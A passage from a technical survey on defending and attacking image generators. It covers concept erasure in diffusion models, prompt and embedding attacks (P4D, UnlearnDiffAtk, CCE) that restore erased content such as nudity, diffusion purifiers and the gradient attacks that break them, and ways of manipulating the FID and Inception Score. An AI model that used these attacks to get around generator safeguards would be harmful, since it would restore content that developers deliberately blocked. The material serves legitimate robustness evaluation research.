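| AdvUnlearn | 7.8% | 19.7% | 16.9% | 21.1% | 57.8% | 15.04 | 29.3 |
| STEREO | 3.5% | 29.6% | 7.8% | 31.0% | 5.6% | 15.70 | 30.2 |
| S-GRACE | 2.1% | 14.8% | 5.6% | 12.7% | 59.9% | 15.01 | 29.4 |

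S-GRACE was more robust than AdvUnlearn against the three prompt attacks at nearly the same image quality. It did much worse on broader concepts. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 39 and 38 per cent of cases for violence, and in 66 and 73 per cent for illegal activity. The search found embeddings that did not represent these concepts well, and the outer update can only suppress what the search finds.

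When Yin and colleagues removed the term that protects related prompts, the attack success rate fell to zero, but FID rose to 87. Every attack fails on a model that can no longer produce recognisable images, so a low success rate means little without image quality scores such as FID.

### Attacks that training did not include

The CCE column shows how much protection can depend on the choice of attack. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE both train on altered embeddings found by short searches. CCE uses far more computation to learn its embedding, and it recovered nudity in more than half of the cases. STEREO trains on embeddings from CCE itself, so its 5.6 per cent does not show that it resists unfamiliar attacks. STEREO was weaker than AdvUnlearn against P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk.

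Zhang and colleagues had already found the same weakness. In their tests, CCE succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 39 per cent of cases for nudity, 28 per cent for Van Gogh and 36 per cent for churches. Two other attacks, which search for real words, succeeded in at most 6 per cent of cases for any concept. AdvUnlearn therefore resisted new ways of choosing words fairly well, but not an attacker who could supply an embedding directly. Anyone can do this with a downloaded open model, but not by typing prompts into a website.

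Li and colleagues changed both the erasure target and the attack used in training. Their method, AEGIS, steers away from an optimised embedding near the centre of the whole group of related words, rather than from the word "nudity". It needs no set of ordinary prompts. A penalty keeps the weights near their original values, but only when its gradient conflicts with the erasure gradient. For nudity, the P4D attack succeeded in 12.1 per cent of cases, UnlearnDiffAtk in 8.5 and Ring-A-Bell in 3.5. FID rose from 16.7 to 17.4 and the CLIP score fell from 31.1 to 30.3.

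However, the paper's comparison with AdvUnlearn is misleading because it combines the attack success rate of the denoiser version, 64.8 per cent, with the FID and CLIP score of the text-encoder version. Attacks on the text-encoder version succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test, so AEGIS is still ahead, but by much less.

### Removing a concept without attack prompts

Instead of searching for attacks, *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to generate pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a topless woman in a garden and a woman in a summer dress in a garden. A discriminator learns to tell the two kinds apart from their embeddings, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The training, which took five seconds, is adversarial only in the GAN sense.

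They prove that

$$R_c\le R_{\neg c}+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}$$

where $R_c$ is the probability that a prompt asking for the concept produces it, $R_{\neg c}$ is the same probability for harmless prompts, and $d_{\mathcal H}$ measures how well a classifier can tell their embeddings apart. The bound is not a certificate against attacks, because $R_c$ is an average over a chosen distribution of prompts and an attacker looks for the exceptions.

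TEA generalised well to attacks not used in its training. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ready-made prompts from three attack tools succeeded in an average of 1.1 per cent of cases with TEA, 1.4 per cent with AdvUnlearn and 92.6 per cent with no defence. The CLIP score was 30.7 with TEA, 29.2 with AdvUnlearn and 31.5 with no defence. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer flow-matching model, TEA lowered the average success rate from 42.8 to 7.5 per cent and the CLIP score from 32.3 to 31.1. Farashah and colleagues leave open whether someone could restore the concept by training the model further.

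Defences cannot be ranked by comparing these percentages across papers. P4D succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 1.1 per cent of cases when Farashah and colleagues reused existing prompts, 19.7 per cent when Yin and colleagues optimised new prompts against the defended model, and 80.1 per cent when Li and colleagues tested the weaker denoiser version of AdvUnlearn.

### Damage to related concepts

General quality scores can miss harm to concepts related to the erased one, because ordinary captions seldom mention them. Farashah and colleagues measured this harm by erasing celebrities and checking whether a face-recognition system could still identify generated pictures of 100 others. The system identified 89.8 per cent of the pictures from the original model, 89.7 per cent after TEA had erased one person and 82.6 per cent after it had erased ten. AdvUnlearn preserved fewer of the other faces than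 TEA for every number of erased celebrities tested.

The damage to painting styles was greater. After TEA erased Van Gogh's style, pictures in that style differed from the original model's by an LPIPS of 0.40, and pictures in other artists' styles differed by 0.18. AdvUnlearn changed Van Gogh's style by the same amount and the others by 0.22. Both defences therefore changed styles they were not meant to remove about half as much as they changed Van Gogh's.

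A wider search can increase this kind of damage. When Yin and colleagues doubled the number of harmful embeddings per round from 8 to 16, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell only from 12.7 to 12.0 per cent, while FID rose from 15.0 to 16.0. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for RECE, a very fast method that edits the weights with a formula. RECE was slightly more robust than the paper's own method but degraded general concepts.

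### Few-step models and smoothness

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which takes dozens of steps per picture. Many newer generators are distilled, meaning that they are trained to reproduce a slower model's results in one to four steps. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) found that erasure works less well on distilled models. With ESD, the share of explicit prompts that produced detectable nudity fell from 24 to 8 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but only from 32 to 15 per cent in its distilled version, Turbo.

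They suspected that distillation makes a model more sensitive, so they estimated local Lipschitz constants. For each of 500 pictures, they perturbed the noisy latent in several random directions and kept the largest change in the predicted velocity relative to the size of the perturbation. They repeated this by perturbing the weights.

| Distilled model and reference | Sensitivity to the latent, relative to the reference | Sensitivity to the weights, relative to the reference |
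|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo and SD3.5 Large | 1.81 | 2.32 |
| FLUX Schnell and FLUX Dev | 4.78 | 4.37 |
| FLUX SCFM and FLUX Dev | 1.01 | 1.07 |

The two heavily distilled models were clearly more sensitive, although FLUX Dev may not be Schnell's teacher. Sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation, because FLUX SCFM was about as smooth as its teacher, yet nudity was harder to erase from it. After ESD, 8.4 per cent of its pictures contained nudity, compared with 5.7 per cent for FLUX Dev. Ziv and Sharif also blame the way distillation builds prompt guidance into the weights, which distorts the direction that ESD is meant to reverse. Their own method, DICE, adapts the erasure to the distilled model and reduced FLUX Schnell's rate to 4.6 per cent, while the earlier methods they tested left it at 16.1 per cent or more.

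Ziv and Sharif made all these estimates with an empty prompt, so they do not measure the models' sensitivity to text. A literature search found no study that imposes a Lipschitz bound on an image generator's text encoder or conditioning layers and tests the result. Related theoretical work assumes some form of smoothness. *Corruption-Aware Training of Latent Video Diffusion Models for Robust Text-to-Video Generation* (2025) assumes that the layers are Lipschitz and derives limits on the effect of a perturbed condition. *Semantic-aware Data Augmentation for Text-to-image Synthesis* (2023) derives a Lipschitz condition from text embeddings to image features by assuming that both behave linearly.

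Such a bound could still be useful for concept erasure. Suppose the picture for an erased prompt is at least $d$ away from any picture that shows the concept, and the whole sampler amplifies changes in the condition by at most $C$. With the same noise, an attacker would have to move the condition by at least $d/C$ to bring the concept back. This would rule out smaller adjustments to the embedding, but not a synonym whose embedding is farther away.

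### Protecting one concept or every prompt

Concept erasure does not defend against most small changes to a prompt. Attack success rate measures whether an erased concept, such as nudity or Van Gogh's style, returns, so it does not count a misspelling that turns a dog into a cat. AdvUnlearn trains the model to respond to 243 ordinary prompts as it did before erasure, but it does not perturb those prompts, so nothing in its training protects against small changes to them.

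Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP text encoders for general stability instead. Their method, LEAF, looks for the most harmful one-character change to each caption $S$ and trains the encoder $f_\theta$ to undo its effect:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_S\ \max_{S'}\ \|f_{\theta_0}(S)-f_\theta(S')\|_2^2$$

The altered caption $S'$ must not contain a new English word, because a one-letter change can change the caption's meaning, and the picture should then change too. Without this rule, the encoder became too insensitive, and accuracy on an image-labelling task fell from 74.7 to 65.5 per cent.

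In a search task with two altered characters per query, ordinary CLIP ranked the right picture first 31 per cent of the time, and a version with hardened text and image encoders did so 40 per cent of the time. On unaltered queries, the two were almost equal, at 49.1 and 48.7 per cent. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the hardened text encoders into SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, the pictures it made under attack matched the original captions better. These results were measured against particular attacks and do not guarantee robustness. *ProTIP* (2024) provides a statistical check on text-to-image models, but it covers random character changes, which are usually less harmful than chosen ones.

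LEAF would not block unwanted content. It preserves the meaning of every caption, including one that asks for nudity, so a misspelt request for nudity might work more reliably than before. A developer who wants both kinds of protection would have to erase the concept first and then stabilise the edited encoder, so that misspelt requests also lead to the safe response.

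## How far the robustness measurements can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence for these defences comes from attacks, which give only a lower limit on the worst case, while a certificate gives an upper one. For any generator,

$$G_{\text{found}}\ \le\ G_{\max}\ \le\ L$$

where $G_{\text{found}}$ is the largest gain that an attack found, $G_{\max}$ is the largest gain that exists, and $L$ is a proved bound. A defence can lower $G_{\text{found}}$ by lowering $G_{\max}$, which makes the model more robust, or by making the search harder, which does not. The attack results look the same in both cases.

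### Purifiers and long gradient chains

Researchers have already overestimated the robustness of purifiers, which clean a picture before a classifier labels it, because successful attacks were harder to find. DiffPure, a well-known purifier, adds enough noise to mask a perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Its tests measure robust accuracy, the share of attacked pictures that the classifier still labels correctly.

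A white-box attacker needs the gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, but storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations. The adjoint method solves an equation backwards to recover the gradient, which saves memory but introduces numerical errors. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change a picture. It works much less well for diffusion purifiers, which noticeably alter even clean pictures.

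In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) backpropagated directly through the defence, or through a version with fewer denoising steps when memory ran out. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Purifier | Attack with BPDA | Attack with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
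| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.2% | 0.0% |

The adjoint method also overestimated DiffPure's robust accuracy, at 74.4 per cent, as did AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at 63.6 per cent. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with gradients averaged over many noise draws. *ADBM* (2024) re-tested DiffPure with full gradients, many noise draws and many attack steps, and reported a robust accuracy of 45.8 per cent, close to Lee and Kim's figure.

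Exact gradients no longer require unusual hardware. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) save only the picture between steps and recompute each step when the gradient passes back through it. This takes longer but needs little memory, however many steps there are. Their attack cut one diffusion purifier's robust accuracy to 35.3 per cent, compared with 67.7 per cent under an earlier attack designed for such purifiers. The technique does not depend on a classifier, so researchers could use it to attack LipsFlower through all 100 of its steps.

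Simple defences have the same problem. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), JPEG compression showed robustness against an attacker who didn't know about it, but an attack that took it into account removed most of that robustness.

### How random noise hides a weakness

Purifiers draw new noise on every run, so an attacker optimises a perturbation against one set of draws and the purifier then uses another. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* measured how much of the apparent robustness came from this mismatch by repeating the attacks with the same noise in the attack and the test. The perturbation limits were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

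| Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Attack, fresh noise | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Attack averaged over noise draws, fresh noise | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Attack, same noise in attack and test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Holding the noise fixed lowered robust accuracy by about 48 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on ImageNet. The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, which approximates gradients, so attacks with more accurate gradients might lower robust accuracy on ImageNet further.

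Averaging over noise draws helped the attacker little. Perturbations optimised for two different noise draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the best perturbation for the test noise to 0.17, so the attack was still far from the best direction.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* separated the noise that a purifier adds at the start from the noise it draws while denoising. A DDIM purifier, which has only the first kind, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. A DDPM purifier has both kinds and kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew both. In practice, an attacker can know the noise if they learn the seed of the random number generator.

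*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* treats the fixed-noise figure as the genuine robustness. That is too pessimistic for an attacker who cannot predict the noise, because such an attacker has to choose one perturbation $\delta$ for all noise draws $\xi$:

$$\max_\delta\ P_\xi(\text{wrong label})\ \le\ P_\xi(\text{some }\delta\text{ gives a wrong label})$$

The right-hand side is the failure rate when the attacker can tailor $\delta$ to each noise draw. The true robust accuracy under fresh noise on CIFAR-10 is therefore at most 59.3 per cent, because an attack has already lowered it to that level. It is at least the accuracy that would remain under a perfect fixed-noise attack. The 23.7 per cent figure estimates that lower limit, and a stronger attack could reduce it.

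The same experiments support gain as a measure of robustness. With fixed noise, three versions of the purifier had average gains of 0.195, 0.231 and 0.281 for small random perturbations, and robust accuracies of 34.9, 23.7 and 10.9 per cent respectively. But gain depends on the direction of the perturbation. The purifiers strongly shrink changes that make a picture look unnatural and barely shrink changes that turn one plausible picture into another. An average over random directions reflects almost entirely the first kind.

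### Fixed and fresh noise in a generator

A generator makes the picture $g(y,\xi)$ from input $y$ and noise $\xi$. A fixed-noise test measures $\|g(y+\delta,\xi)-g(y,\xi)\|$, the change caused by the perturbation $\delta$ alone. A fresh-noise test measures $\|g(y+\delta,\xi')-g(y,\xi)\|$, where $\xi'$ is a new draw. This is the difference a user would see between two ordinary runs, and it includes variation that would occur without an attack.

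In the CIFAR-10 purifier, the ordinary variation from fresh noise is much larger than the effect of a small random perturbation. With fixed noise, inputs scattered at a distance of about 1.0 around a clean picture produced outputs at a distance of 0.24 from their centre. With fresh noise, the distance was 3.28, whether or not the input varied. Averaging $n$ runs shrinks the random part by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so it would take about 185 runs per input to reduce it to the size of the perturbation's effect. A fresh-noise test with only a few runs could therefore make almost any model seem unaffected by the perturbation.

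A fixed-noise test can also overstate a generator's vulnerability. For example, a generator might return the fractional part of $\xi+1000y$, where $\xi$ is uniform between 0 and 1. With $\xi$ fixed, changing $y$ by 0.0003 usually moves the output by 0.3, a gain of 1,000. But the outputs are uniform between 0 and 1 for every $y$, so only a user who reuses a seed would notice the attack.

Low movement under fixed noise is the stronger result because it limits how much the output distribution can change. The Wasserstein distance between the outputs for $y$ and those for $y+\delta$ can't exceed the average fixed-noise movement, since pairing the runs by their noise is one way to turn the first distribution into the second. If the fixed-noise movement is large, a fresh-noise test is needed to find out whether the distribution has changed as well. A fair study reports both tests, and the fresh-noise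 test should compare runs on the perturbed input with repeated runs on the original to show the ordinary variation.

The purifier measurements may not carry over to other generators. They come from models that work directly on pixels and start from a supplied picture, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* leaves latent diffusion and flow matching to future work.

### Quality scores that an attacker can move

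Even with a strong attack, the score that measures the damage can mislead. FID and the Inception Score both rely on Inception, an ordinary image classifier. The Inception Score is high when the classifier labels each picture confidently and the set covers many labels. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues attacked both scores in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022). To raise FID, they used PGD to move each real picture's Inception features as far as possible from their original values. They also optimised random noise until Inception responded to it as it does to real pictures.

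| Pictures | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 11.5 | 0 | 250.7 | 0 |
| Real, each value changed by at most 0.005 | 2.6 | 142 | 3.1 | 3,013 |
| Real, each value changed by at most 0.01 | 2.5 | 473 | 2.9 | 7,929 |
| Optimised noise | 94.9 | 9.9 | 136.8 | 1.05 |

The optimised noise scores far better than the perturbed photographs, even though the photographs look normal and the noise looks like noise. A rise in FID under attack therefore does not prove that the pictures look worse.

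To make FID more robust, Alfarra and colleagues adversarially trained Inception on perturbed ImageNet pictures, then applied the usual FID formula to the new features. They called the resulting metric R-FID. Under the 0.01 attack on ImageNet, the more robust of their two versions gave an R-FID of 4.5, compared with an FID of 7,929. These scores are not directly comparable because they use different features, but R-FID does not always produce smaller numbers. For StyleGAN2 faces, R-FID was 113.8 and FID was 2.65.

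R-FID also rose steadily as Alfarra and colleagues blurred pictures or added noise, as a quality score should. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is plainly visible, gave an R-FID of 61.3, while an attack that changed each value by at most 0.02 gave 92.1. R-FID is much harder to manipulate than FID, but a small perturbation can still raise it more than obvious damage does.

FID has a weakness that better features cannot fix, because it compares only the mean and covariance of the features, and different sets of pictures can share both. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, optimised noise images to match just these two statistics. The noise images scored better (FID 24.7) than real pictures held back for comparison (58.6). Both numbers are high because each set had only 512 pictures. R-FID uses the same two statistics, so it has the same weakness. Generators are not normally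 optimised for the score, but developers can create the problem by training on it. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for cases where a generator improves quickly on the features used in training and much more slowly on others.

FID scores also vary by chance between training runs. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same flow model 25 times with different random seeds and generated ten sets of pictures from each trained model. The models' average FIDs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new pictures from the same model, so error bars based only on repeated sampling are far too small. They recommend treating gaps below about 1.3 per cent, the standard deviation between training runs, as inconclusive.

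Even that standard is lenient for comparing two methods with one training run each, because the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8 per cent. A gap would need to be roughly 3.5 per cent before chance became an unlikely explanation. The change from 91.54 to 91.27 with Lee and colleagues' hardened encoder is far smaller than that and could easily be chance. LipsFlower's rise from 37.05 to 40.77 is probably real. The spread may differ for other models and datasets. Scores for face models raise a further doubt, because *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID rates diffusion models on FFHQ lower than people do.

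### What a certificate for a label covers

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves robustness guarantees for diffusion models used as classifiers. The classifier adds noise to a picture and uses the denoiser to restore it once for each possible label. It repeats this at many noise levels and chooses the label with the smallest weighted error.

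The guarantee needs no limit on the network's weights, because averaging over noise smooths any function with a limited range. If $h$ always lies between 0 and 1, then the slope of its average over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ satisfies

$$\left|\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}\,h(x+\sigma\epsilon)\right|=\frac1\sigma\,\big|\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\,h(x+\sigma\epsilon)]\big|\le\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

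however steep $h$ is. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to the denoising errors and obtain a Lipschitz constant $L$ for each label's probability. If the leading label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the label cannot change while

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{p_A-p_B}{2L}$$

With their constant, this radius cannot exceed 0.39, even for a completely certain classifier. In practice it averaged 0.0002. Ignoring the lower noise levels, where $1/\sigma$ is large, raised the average to 0.156. The certificate is weak because it assumes the probabilities change at the maximum rate all the way from the original picture to the perturbed one.

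To get a tighter certificate, Chen and colleagues turned to randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are now shares of the vote. For $\sigma=0.25$ and a vote of 99 to 1 per cent, the radius is 0.58, and it has no upper limit as the vote becomes unanimous. Chen and colleagues had to adapt the diffusion classifier to pictures that are already noisy. Certified accuracy in the next table is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly with at least the stated radius.

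| Dataset | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 is a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 brightness levels. The usual attack limit of 8/255 allows changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74, which is larger than every radius in the table. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the vote shares are estimated from 10,000 noisy copies. The best CIFAR-10 results took about a billion network evaluations per picture.

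None of this limits how far a generated image can move. A certificate for a label remains valid if a picture of a cat changes to a different cat, or if a restored portrait changes to another person with the same label. The method is also hard to transfer to image generators, because it takes a vote among labels and pictures can't be combined that way. Averaging the pictures instead would blur them and give a poor guarantee. For an output of $D$ values between 0 and 1, the smoothing argument bounds the gain of the average picture by $\sqrt D/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. With $\sigma=0.25$, that is about 88 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 1,400 at 512 × 512 pixels. Barrett and colleagues' certificate for small VAEs does cover the picture itself, but only with a large tolerance.

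### What a convincing test needs

Researchers should design the attack with knowledge of the defence, use exact gradients through every sampling step, and target the final image. They should add attack steps, random starting points and noise draws until the damage stops increasing, as *ADBM* did for DiffPure. Comparing the attack with random perturbations of the same size is a useful check. If the optimised attack does little more damage than they do, it may have failed, and the result is weak evidence for the defence.

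Testing several perturbation sizes shows where protection ends. Lu and Chen's adversarially trained VAE scored higher on SSIM than the ordinary one under small latent attacks but lower under large ones, so a test at a single size could have favoured either model. The range should include sizes well above those used in training and extend until even the defended model fails, because if it never fails, the attack is probably broken.

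Making a generator worse can lower its gain. For example, blending every output equally with a plain grey image halves the gain but offers no protection. A defended model should therefore be compared with an ordinary model that has the same clean FID and LPIPS, such as one trained for less time or one whose outputs are slightly blurred. If the two are equally stable, the defence has added no stability beyond what the loss of detail provides.

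A fair comparison uses the same amount of compute to train each model and the same amount to attack it, with each attack designed for the model it targets. Briglia and colleagues' method makes training about 2.5 times slower, so the ordinary model should be allowed up to about 2.5 times as much training time. Both models should be trained several times with different seeds, because Dufour and colleagues found that a lucky seed can reach a given FID with as little as half the compute of an unlucky one.
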